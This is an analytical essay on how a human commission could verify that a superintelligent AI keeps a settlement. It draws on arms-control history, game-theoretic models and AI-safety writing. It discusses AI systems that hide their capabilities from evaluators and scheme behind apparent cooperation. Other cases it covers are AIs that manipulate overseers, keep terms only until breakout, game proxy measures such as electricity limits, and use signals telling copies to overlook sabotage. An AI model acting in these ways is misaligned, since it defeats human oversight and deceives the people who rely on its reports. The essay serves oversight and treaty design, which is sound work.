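# Verifying whether a more capable mind keeps an agreement

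## Why checking is hard when the other party is more capable

Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping its terms. Arms inspectors do it when they count missiles in silos, and auditors do it when they compare a company's accounts with its bank statements. These checkers are roughly as clever as the people they check. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, have begun to ask how humans could tell whether a much more capable AI is keeping an agreement with them. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, so every answer is an inference from sources such as arms control, game theory, chess or experiments on present AI systems. Some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

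### An agreement to check

Suppose humans and a superintelligent AI have reached a settlement in which the AI accepts two terms. It will not act inside a listed set of homes, schools, courts and elections, or steer what happens in them from outside. It will also keep its use of electricity and land within fixed limits. In return, humans will not interfere with what it does elsewhere. Once a year a human commission must publish a report on whether the AI has kept both terms.

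An agreement is a set of terms, accepted by both parties, that states what each may and may not do. A party complies when it acts within the terms and violates them when it doesn't, whether or not anyone notices. The AI is the stronger party, and the commission verifies compliance for the weaker one. The commission's work has two parts that people often confuse. Monitoring means collecting evidence about conduct, such as meter readings, satellite images and interviews with teachers. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the AI is keeping the terms. A commission can monitor well and verify badly, for instance if it has ten million meter readings but doesn't know which buildings belong to the AI.

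Two quantities describe how good the commission is: its detection probability, which is the chance that it notices a violation if one happens, and how often it raises a false alarm, which is a finding of violation when there was none. Both are needed to judge it. A commission that announced a violation every year without checking would have a detection probability of 100%, but it would be worthless because it would also raise a false alarm in every year the AI complied. A false alarm could end a settlement that was working.

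The commission cannot foresee every way of breaking the terms, it may receive its evidence through the AI, and the AI may influence its members' judgement.

### Breaches nobody thought of

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, opens with this anecdote and explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, and Deep Blue's own programmers had to give up that ability in order to build it.

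A reader commenting on a related entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would be running Deep Blue very slowly. The commission could predict the AI this way only if it had the AI's code, everything the AI had seen, and as much computing power as the AI.

Vinge's point rules out less than it first seems to. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and probably would. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about each move from either machine, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move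 from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the observer missed, while an odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The commission ought to interpret the AI's puzzling conduct as it would interpret Deep Blue's puzzling moves. It should not assume that a large installation is harmless because it has no apparent purpose. But the commission is worse off than Deep Blue's programmers in one respect, because they knew their machine's goal and the commission knows only what the AI has promised.

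The difficulty also depends on where the AI can act. People already know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them there. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an intermediate case, in which a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. An AI that trades, builds and talks to people is not confined in this way, and an agreement that confined it would be easier to check.

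A more capable party could breach an agreement in ways the other party cannot foresee. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that humans cannot give an example of an option that no human could have thought of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he imagines humans who serve ants. In one scenario, the humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. If we added to this scenario an ant commission that counted dead anteaters, it would report excellent compliance every year, even though the humans had bred the anteaters themselves.

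Conitzer also considers the natural remedy of permitting the humans only actions that ants can recognise. Under this rule, the humans could not use an antifungal against the fungus that is killing the colonies, even though they understand it. He doubts that even this rule would protect the ants, since humans could still herd them towards anteaters by recognisable means. The settlement above seems to lose less under such a rule, because its human signatories are asking the AI to stay away rather than to help. Conitzer's analogy also assumes a gap as wide as that between humans and ants, and he suspects that many people who work on controlling AI have a smaller one in mind.

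### Evidence that passes through the AI

Even when the commission has anticipated a type of breach, it can detect one only if evidence reaches it. If the AI runs the power grid, for example, the readings that show whether it has stayed under its agreed limit come from software that it maintains. The engineers who could contradict those readings rely on the same software.

The problem extends to checking tools that the AI itself supplies. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online If Anyone Builds It essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, considers an AI that offers humans a method for reading its internal parameters to see whether it is lying. The essay argues that humans could not tell whether the method was real. If the AI is not very intelligent, it may be wrong about how it will behave once it has grown,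 and if it is very intelligent, it can probably fool them. The essay also argues that an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards is clever enough to leave itself a way around them.

An AI's test results are also evidence that the AI produces. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI whose overseers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. Let V be the value to the AI of being allowed to continue, and η the probability that an evaluation exposes the concealment. The AI gains by hiding its capability if it loses less than (1 − η)V by doing so. If V is 100 and the evaluation catches nine concealments in ten, a capable AI still hides whenever it loses less than 10 by hiding. In the model's equilibria, every highly capable AI hides, including those that care about humans, because they also want to continue. The result assumes, among other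 things, that highly capable AIs are not too common and that capability and goodwill are independent. An AI that hides its abilities has given the commission bad evidence, but the commission cannot conclude from this that the AI is hostile.

Every instrument used to verify an agreement needs a check, and so does whatever checks the instrument. The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which is mostly about rival powers using AIs to negotiate, concedes this regress but argues that an agreement needs only sufficient, not perfect, verification. Many facts are discoverable, large-scale concealment is hard, and parties may accept some remaining doubt if the alternative is bad enough. This argument is right as far as it goes, but its evidence comes from human treaties and legal systems, where nobody on the other side could outthink every inspector at once.

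### The commissioners themselves

The AI could manipulate the commissioners who read the evidence instead of tampering with the evidence itself. It might write their news summaries or advise the ministers who appoint them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own reasoning, and a manipulated commissioner would typically believe she had weighed the evidence and found it reassuring. A second inspector with a clean instrument can expose a forged reading, but a manipulated commissioner may see no reason to send one.

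If Anyone Builds It gives a relevant example, though for a slightly different purpose. A salesman wants $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it is broken, so she should buy it only if she is more than 80% confident that it works. If he talks her from 70% up to 85%, he makes the sale without changing the car. The salesmen in the essay are cleverer than their customers, can tell which customers cannot judge a car, and sell them the broken cars.

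### Why checking can be easier than doing

The verifier still has one large advantage in that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check, because the checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver did it, and the test is the same however skilled or dishonest the solver is.

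Chess is a similar example, but with an opponent. A novice who loses to a grandmaster usually cannot say which move lost the game, but he can see that his king is under attack and has no escape. Vinge's point does not apply here, because it concerns predicting moves in advance, and the novice only has to recognise the position in front of him. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has turned this gap between finding and checking into an exact theory of proofs.

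It is less clear how much of this advantage carries over to the commission. Sudoku and chess have short rules, everything on the board is visible, and the claim to be checked is a positive one, such as that a solution is correct or a position is checkmate. The commission has to assess a negative claim, that nothing the AI did all year broke the terms. Inspectors could find a thousand warehouses empty without proving compliance, because a single secret data centre elsewhere would be a violation. So the advantage helps most once somebody has pointed to a suspected breach, and much less with the search for one. The help may also come late, just as the novice is certain that he has lost only when the game is over.

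Of the settlement's two terms, the resource limit is easier to check, because electricity use can be measured and large power plants are hard to hide. The other is harder, because the commission's members could have every relevant fact and still disagree about whether someone had quietly steered an election.

### Early deals and standing settlements

People who write about agreements with AIs discuss two quite different arrangements. One is a short deal with an AI that exists before any AI can overpower humanity. The standard proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while hiding goals its developers did not intend. It counts as early, roughly, if it has no more than about a 1% chance of ending a period of very rapid AI progress with significant control over the future. Humans would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation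 that represents its interests. In return, it might show how it has been deceiving them, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side.

The other arrangement is a standing settlement with a superintelligence, like the one the commission must report on. It has no completion date, and the party that has to keep it may not be the one that signed it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI that matures into a superintelligence with an adult who does not feel bound by promises made at age four, though it warns against relying too heavily on the comparison.

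For short deals, Redwood Research and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* both say that humans can verify much of what an early AI has to offer, some of it immediately and some only later, but that a promise not to seize power is among the hardest things to check. Transformer's article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* is more pessimistic, saying that an AI's promise not to kill us "seems impossible to verify". For lasting settlements, *If Anyone Builds It* says that humans could in theory tell which AIs would keep their promises, but only with an understanding of AI minds that they don't have now. *Freeing Thucydides* is more hopeful, but in the settlements it describes, the AIs check one another and humans trust the AIs.

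Verifying a treaty between governments about AI is a different problem from verifying an agreement with a more capable mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking chips. Verification would be hard, but the parties would all be human, and the agreement aims to prevent superintelligence from being built.

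### Willingness and punishment

The commission's ability to tell whether the AI is complying is separate from the AI's willingness to comply and from anyone's ability to act against it if it doesn't. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would not value promises for their own sake and would have no practical reason to keep them. It then argues that even if an AI could bind itself, the deal would still fail because humans would have no way to know that it had done so. Conversely, an AI could resent every term but be easy to check, and comply because it would lose too much by violating the agreement.

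The philosopher Goldstein (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the theory of why states fight to humans and AIs. Information failures arise because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Commitment problems arise even when both sides have all the facts. If power is shifting towards the AI, both sides can see that it will want better terms later, and that alone weakens any promise it makes today. Goldstein adds that limits on a conflict usually rest on things both sides have, such as cities and civilians, and that an AI may have neither. The protected sphere in the settlement has this weakness because the AI has no equivalent of its own.

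Mohseni gives conditions that show how little detection can do without leverage. For an AI that cares nothing for humans, let θ be the fraction of its output that it could produce without them, and γ the loss that humans could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. Let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI existed. An agreement that the AI prefers to no agreement can leave humans better off than before only if x is less than (1 − θ) + γ. Suppose humans need 10%, the AI can produce 95% of its output alone, and humans could destroy 2%. The right side is then 5% + 2% = 7%, which is less than 10%, so no such agreement exists. The inequality does not include the probability of detection, so even a commission that detected every violation would not change it.

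In another of Mohseni's results, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Some variants leave humans a share of resources and others leave nothing. Monitors have a probability q of catching a variant that leaves nothing, and when they catch one they take away a fraction σ of its resources. The variants that leave nothing spread whenever σ times q is less than the share that the others give up. If that share is 20% and the penalty takes half, monitors must catch at least 40% of the variants that leave nothing to stop them from spreading. If humans can no longer impose any penalty, no detection probability is high enough.

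Monitors drawn from the same AI population can also become less effective, because q falls as uncaring variants spread among them. If the monitors would catch 80% at the start, then on the same numbers the uncaring variants die out while they make up less than half of the population and take over once they make up more than half. Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, and building devices that bind the AI while humans can still halt the move to more capable systems. Reports of violations are most useful in that period, because humans can still respond by stopping.

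## Writing terms whose breach can be observed

The commission can report a violation only if a term clearly prohibits the conduct, and the settlement's terms don't always do so. For example, a photograph can't show that an AI is "steering" a school from outside. A drafter would therefore prefer observable terms, whose breach people can see without knowing what the other party was thinking. Observers could see a breach of "No machine that the AI controls will operate inside a courthouse" but not of "The AI will not seek influence over the courts," although the first term covers much less.

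### What humans can check now and what they can check only later

The taxonomy of barriers to early deals, a 2026 post, lists what humans might want to buy from a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. They might want evidence that it is misaligned, useful work such as safety research, or its restraint from attempting a takeover. Some of these goods are immediately verifiable, meaning humans can confirm them on receipt. Others are only retroactively verifiable, so humans must wait, perhaps for years, until they have better tools to check them.

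Evidence of misalignment is the easiest thing to check. If an AI reveals a code that its copies use to tell each other to overlook sabotage, researchers can send the code to another copy and see whether it responds. A confession without such evidence is weaker, because an AI might confess for the payment. Developers also cannot simply train AIs to confess. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an online proposal, points out that rewarding an AI in training for calling itself misaligned would teach it to do so whether or not it was true.

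Breaches are harder to observe in research, because humans may need months or years to tell whether safety research is any good, and a saboteur would take care to make its work look good. A partial remedy discussed in the taxonomy is that the AI might work honestly because it can't rule out getting caught. But an AI has to know a lot about its situation before it can trust a human offer, and an AI that knows that much probably also knows which kinds of work humans can check.

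A promise not to take over is even harder to verify. As the taxonomy notes, evidence of misalignment can come from one copy of the AI on one occasion, whereas this promise has to bind nearly every copy, in every high-stakes situation, for a long time. The AI can give up some of its means of takeover, for example by revealing a security hole it left in a company's software, but humans still couldn't tell whether it had kept another for later, when they would trust it more. Buyers should therefore discount the promise. If the AI's restraint would be worth 100 to them and they think the promise has a 20% chance of securing it, they should pay at most 20.

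Restraint becomes much easier to verify if the deal removes the AI's means of taking over, or if human oversight improves sharply. The taxonomy also suggests a deal in which the AI does a month of honest work, which humans use to train a replacement before retiring the original. The AI would want more in return, since it knows it is making itself obsolete, but humans would rely on its promise for a month instead of indefinitely. Both deals replace a promise about future conduct with something the AI hands over now. Only the first is available with a superintelligence, because nobody could retire it.

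### Paying after the check

If humans can check some goods only later, they can also pay later. The escrow in Redwood Research's deal works this way, and it can release the payment in parts as humans validate parts of the AI's conduct. For the final investigation, the developer would have to store the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its important conversations and records of what it did. An agreement that postpones a check therefore needs a term requiring records to be kept from the first day. Redwood Research concedes that the arrangement fails with an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now.

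*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* proposes immediate payment for an AI that discloses its misalignment and later payment for an AI that cooperated when it could have defected. Its condition for when the later payment is enough is easy to derive. Let C be the value of the payment to the AI, T the value to it of an AI takeover, p the chance that humans stay in control even if it defects, and d the amount by which its defection raises the chance of a takeover. If it cooperates, it can expect (p + d)C + (1 − p − d)T. If it defects, it can expect (1 − p)T, because humans who stay in control find out later and pay nothing. Cooperation is better for the AI when

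p × C > d × (T − C).

Suppose the payment is worth 10 to the AI and a takeover is worth 100. An early AI might face p = 0.6 and d = 0.01, so the left side is 6, the right side is 0.9, and it cooperates. A superintelligence might face p = 0.02 and d = 0.9, so the left side is 0.2, the right side is 81, and it would cooperate only if humans offered more than 97. Delayed payment makes up for humans' inability to detect a breach in time only if humans are likely to still be around and in charge when the time comes to check.

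The AI could also deliver first, with humans paying in instalments. This would make humans safer, because a lender has a reason to keep its debtor alive and solvent, and it would let them inspect the goods before paying in full. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the economics of trading on credit to a misaligned superintelligence, and concludes from a simple model that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an acquisitive one would stop short of taking everything. The arrangement only works if the AI wants something that humans will still be able to supply and that the AI could not more easily take or make for itself.

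### A ban or a limit

Arms-control negotiators have long had to choose between banning a weapon and limiting its numbers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see silos and missile submarines but not a missile stored in a shed.

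Under a ban, finding a single forbidden missile proves a violation, however many others exist. Crews, test flights and factories are also evidence, since nobody has an innocent reason for them. If the agreement instead allows 1,000 launchers, an inspector who finds one learns almost nothing until she can account for the rest. A limit therefore needs a full declaration of what each side has and a way to tell one item from another.

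But a ban only suits things that both parties can do without. A settlement with a superintelligence couldn't ban it from using electricity, for example. A ban also loses its main advantage once it has exceptions. If a school is allowed to run its heating on the AI's software, inspectors who find that software in the building have to determine what it is used for, so they must count and classify again.

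A ban does not remove arguments about measurement either. The INF Treaty permitted no missiles of the kind it covered, but the United States and Russia disagreed about whether one Russian cruise missile counted. The United States said the missile broke the treaty, Russia replied that its range was below 500 kilometres, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

A counting rule fixes in advance what counts as one item. The SALT II treaty, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified, counted a missile as carrying several independently aimed warheads if either side had ever tested that type of missile with them. Inspectors therefore did not have to open any nose cones. The rule could overstate a side's forces, but the negotiators accepted this to get a number that both sides could check. A similar rule for the settlement might count every data centre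 at the full power of its grid connection, however little its operator claims to use.

### A quantity or an intention

Drafters like terms about intentions because they can write down what the parties actually want, but breaches of such terms are hard to observe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an example. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is an agreement among humans about how companies should manage their AI systems, not one with a more capable mind, but its wording would still prevent a checker from telling whether someone had breached it.

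According to the text quoted at length in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, companies are to run "robust internal controls" that monitor their models, have an internal team ensure that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which by law may accept only terms that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applies that standard to the accord. The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because they are unfalsifiable. A company that never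 hired an auditor could still have believed that it should. He finds "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly about standards, and a checker could at least find out whether they had met.

Martin's reading is slightly too harsh. In the closing line, as Republic World quotes it, the companies "are committed to doing this", which is more than a belief. But even a firm commitment needs terms that a checker can test. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky, cited in Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies therefore remain free to define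 the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The auditing layer could have read: "By 31 March each year, each company will publish a report by an auditor whom a named public agency has chosen. The report will list every model the company trained in the previous year above a stated amount of computing power, and every known case in which one of them entered an outside system without permission." A journalist could then spot a missing report by checking the date. The new wording would keep certain failures from passing as compliance, but it would not show whether a company's controls were any good.

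Statements of intention are still useful because numerical terms cover only what the drafter thought of. A statement of purpose gives a commission grounds to object when someone obeys the numerical terms in an absurd way. Britain's general anti-abuse rule serves a similar purpose in tax law. Since 2013 it has allowed the tax authority to cancel some advantages that taxpayers obtained within the letter of the law, if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable course of action. The rule depends on officials and judges who can understand a scheme once it is explained. A commission could adopt the same rule for the AI, but it would be least useful against the schemes that worried the commission most, because the commission might not understand them. The safest arrangement is to judge breaches by the numerical terms and use the statement of purpose when the parties revise those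 terms.

### Stages and permits

A settlement can transfer what it promises all at once or in stages. Suppose humans open new territory to the AI in ten equal yearly stages, each only after a clean report. An AI that breaks the terms after the third stage forfeits the other seven. If humans had handed over everything in the first year, they would have nothing left to withhold.

The deterrent weakens as fewer stages remain, and it may end before the last one. If control of six tenths of the territory would allow the AI to seize the rest, the deterrent ends after the sixth stage. A careful drafter would end the schedule well before that point, but a less capable party would struggle to estimate what the AI could do with each share. Staging also creates more occasions for dispute, and the AI may become more capable between stages without any transfer.

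North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States shows the value and limits of carrying out an agreement in stages. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and an American-led consortium agreed to build it two power reactors. The consortium was to deliver the key nuclear components only after North Korea fully complied with international inspections. Inspectors watched the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. In 2002 the American government accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb, and the arrangement collapsed. The staging had limited the loss, because the consortium had not yet delivered the nuclear components. But the inspectors had gathered very little evidence about the country beyond Yongbyon.

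The commission can also check an act before or after it happens. A rule of prior permission would make the AI submit plans for a new power station and wait for approval before building. This prevents harm instead of recording it, and it puts the burden on the AI, because any unapproved building is a violation whatever its purpose. But approval is slow, and the commission must judge plans in which the AI may have hidden something. Some proposals go further and require a proof with each plan. Checks after the act use fewer resources and can cover everything the AI does, but they help only if humans can still undo the act or penalise it.

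An agreement could divide acts by whether anyone can reverse them. The AI could run its existing factories freely and account for what it did at the end of the year, but it would need permission before it launched a spacecraft or released an engineered organism. The drafter has to list the irreversible acts in advance, and the AI may find one that is not on the list.

### The settlement in six clauses

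The table turns the settlement's two terms into clauses that a commission could check. The figures are only for illustration.

| Clause | What the commission observes | Who observes it | Delay | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI uses at most 10 gigawatts, all from power plants on a public register. | Current leaving each plant; heat from unregistered plants | Engineers with the commission's own meters; satellite analysts | Hours at registered plants; weeks or months elsewhere | Small or buried generators; more computing from the same power |
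| The AI runs no machine outside registered sites. | Construction, deliveries, heat and cables | Satellite analysts, customs officers, visiting inspectors | Weeks for a new building; possibly for ever for a rented room | Machines that a human company owns and runs for the AI |
| No device under the AI's control operates in a listed home, school or court. | Devices and their network traffic | Technicians on unannounced visits | Until the next visit | A teacher who asks the AI for advice elsewhere |
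| In the 90 days before a vote, the AI sends voters no messages about it and pays nobody to do so. | Messages that volunteers hand over; campaign accounts | Election officials and auditors | Days to months, perhaps after the vote | Persuasion before the 90 days, or through people who don't know where an idea came from |
| Each day the AI deposits a copy of every instruction it has sent outside its sites. | Whether the deposit arrives and matches the recipients' copies | Archivists and recipients | A day for a missing deposit; years for a false one | Instructions that neither the AI nor the recipient reports |
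| In listed places, clean water, hospital beds and hours of electricity per person stay at or above their first-year levels. | Water samples, bed counts, power cuts | Local laboratories, nurses, residents | Days to a year | Harm to anything that the clause does not name |

The limit on resources is fairly well preserved when written as observable terms. The promise not to steer protected places loses most of its content, because the clauses on devices and elections cover a few visible kinds of interference and omit most of the subtle ones. The daily deposit does little to show compliance today, but it is meant to give a future commission with better tools something to investigate. Staged transfers could depend on all six clauses, with no new territory in any year with a violation.

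### Patience and proxies

The AI could keep all six clauses until it no longer needed to, and until then it would look exactly like an AI that meant to keep them for ever. If a patient deceiver would always produce a clean record, ten clean reports do not change the odds that the commission is dealing with one. Clean reports are evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a deceiver would sometimes slip or lose patience.

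This objection is strongest against terms about conduct, such as the clause on elections, because the AI can comply with them for as long as it likes and then stop. It is weaker against terms that limit what the AI has. An AI with 10 gigawatts and no unregistered machines may have to build something before it can break out, and that construction would itself be a violation that satellites might detect. How much warning this gives depends on the breakout time, the time the AI needs to turn a violation into an irreversible advantage.

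The second part of the objection is that the AI could stay within the limits and still defeat their purpose. The commission cares about how much the AI can do, but it measures gigawatts as a proxy. If the AI doubled the computing it got from each unit of electricity every year, after five years it would do 32 times as much computing within the same limit, and the commission would report full compliance throughout.

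Arms control has the same problem between parties of roughly equal ability. While SALT froze the number of launchers, both sides fitted several warheads to one missile, so the number of warheads kept rising. Under the New START treaty of 2010, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The negotiators on both sides understood these gaps and had chosen some of them. A commission dealing with a superintelligence might not know that a gap was there, a problem Conitzer's ants would also have had if they had counted dead anteaters.

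A drafter can narrow the gap by using several measures that are hard to satisfy together without achieving the aim. For example, the commission could track computing hardware and heat as well as electricity, and lower the electricity limit as efficiency improved. Each addition removes some ways for the AI to satisfy the measures while defeating the aim, but doesn't prove that none remain. A more capable party will usually be better than the drafter at finding any that do.

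### What outcome terms still achieve

The clause on water, hospital beds and electricity is an outcome term. It specifies conditions that humans care about and holds the AI to them, however they might fail, so the commission doesn't have to foresee how the AI might break the agreement. If the AI ruined the water supply in a way no chemist could explain, a laboratory would still find that the water was bad.

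Outcome terms can also spare the commission from having to prove who caused the harm, which would mean winning an argument against a mind that argues better than humans do. The clause could require the AI to restore the water whether or not it caused the damage, much as an insurer pays for a flood it did not cause. The AI would then have to answer for droughts and human negligence, so it might demand something in return. Humans could also neglect their own pipes and rely on the AI to replace the lost water.

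Outcome terms work best for things that people can measure without relying on the AI or on opinions it might have shaped. Water quality meets this test, but a survey asking whether citizens feel free does not, because the AI could change the answers without making anyone freer. Outcome terms also tend to reveal harm after it has begun, and the harm may be permanent. They can also miss a loss of control, since figures for water and hospitals could be good even if the population no longer decided anything for itself.

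Even so, they weaken the objection about patience in a way that other terms do not. If an AI supplies clean water for thirty years only for show, humans have still had clean water for thirty years, whereas an AI that obeys an electricity limit only for show may have given them nothing by the time it breaks out.

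## Deciding how large a violation must be caught, and how soon

Even with all six clauses in force, the commission would miss some breaches. A meter accurate to one part in a thousand can't show whether the AI used 10 gigawatts or 10.005, and nobody may ever notice a rented room with a few computers in it. Arms-control treaties have the same weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), no treaty is "100% verifiable", and analysts instead try to estimate how likely a dangerous violation is to go undetected. The commission therefore has to decide in advance how large a violation it must catch and how soon. If it waits until it finds a breach, it will have to decide while disputing the breach with an AI that argues better than it does.

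### From "adequate" to "effective"

American officials negotiating the SALT limits with the Soviet Union in the 1970s required a treaty to be "adequately verifiable". Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, this meant that American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. The physicist Allan Krass traces the history of the term in *The politics of verification* (1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

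Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the standard before the Senate with an argument he called a "double bind". If the Soviet Union cheated too little to be noticed, it would gain too little to justify the political risk, and if it cheated enough to matter, American intelligence would notice in time. The argument works only if a violation becomes easier to see as it becomes more dangerous. This was roughly true of long-range missiles in silos, because a country with thousands of warheads gains little from ten more and can't add hundreds without silos, crews and test flights.

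The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, administration officials believed that the Soviet Union broke some provisions even when this created no military risk for the United States, and that Washington would be harmed politically if it let such breaches pass. The usual definition of "effective" comes from Paul Nitze, a Reagan arms-control adviser, whose testimony in the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty is quoted in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. If the other side broke the treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect this "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In the 1992 hearings on START, a treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added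 that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the combination the Nitze-Baker standard and considers it the closest thing to an official test.

Krass thought that the change from "adequate" to "effective" was mostly symbolic, and the Congressional Research Service also found the two standards quite similar in practice. But Nitze and Baker each made explicit something the commission could use. Nitze's definition makes the success of the response part of the standard, so a treaty fails the standard if the violator keeps what it gained, even if inspectors catch the violation promptly. Baker's addition covers salami tactics, in which violations that are each too small to justify a response add up to a large one. Finding such a pattern usually takes statistical analysis.

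### Whether every breach counts

Krass describes a "legalistic" school that thought a verifier should care even about breaches that make no military difference. Its members regarded a treaty as a contract and insisted on every term. They argued that a party that is careless about small obligations may not be trustworthy about large ones, and that it may be committing small breaches to find out whether anyone will object.

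Krass's objection is mainly practical. Monitors who want to catch every breach have to look more closely and at more things, so they raise more false alarms. Some suspicion also remains after an accusation has been explained away. In the conclusion to his SIPRI study, he argues that the only workable standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. The commission would have the same problem with false alarms. If it made 50,000 checks a year and one in a thousand wrongly showed a breach, it would get 50 false findings even if the AI complied perfectly, and it couldn't treat each one as grounds for ending the settlement.

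The INF Treaty's record includes both kinds of breach. American inspectors found two missiles that the Soviet Union should have removed from a base. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes most of the listed violations to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure, and notes that in the same period the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles that could have carried 3,154 warheads.

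A more awkward case involved 72 SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the treaty, that the Soviet Union had passed to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The United States learned about them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. The American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. By Krass's standard the 72 missiles were minor, since the Soviet Union had destroyed about 25 times as many. A legalist would reply that the number didn't matter, because the Americans had learned something about how far they could trust the Soviet Union.

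The legalists' case is stronger against a superintelligence than it was against the Soviet Union. Soviet officers could break a complicated treaty by mistake. A very capable AI that went slightly over its electricity limit would be less likely to have done so by mistake, just as an odd move from Deep Blue is probably not a blunder. Krass's standard also assumes that the verifier can tell which violations matter, and the commission often couldn't. But a more capable AI would not reduce the false alarms, which would come from the commission's own instruments. The best compromise is probably to record every apparent breach and ask the AI to explain it, while reserving drastic responses for violations that could become dangerous. The record would also help the commission find Baker's patterns.

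Krass also describes a stricter school, which he calls metaphysical. Its favourite saying was that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition, even if the Soviets hid nothing. The worry behind the saying is more reasonable when the other party is a superintelligence, which could probably hide things very well. Even so, if the commission demanded proof that the AI had hidden nothing, it would have to reject every settlement, because no evidence could provide that proof. When a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. The commission should likewise compare the risks of an imperfect settlement with the risks of having none.

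### A standard in kilograms and days

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses numerical standards to check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't rule out the possibility of making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

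| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

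To meet the agency's inspection goal for a facility, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, and return often enough to conclude that nobody took that much at once. They therefore have reason to visit a store of plutonium metal much more often than a store of reactor fuel. A country could also take the same amount in many small portions, which inspectors look for in the facility's accounts.

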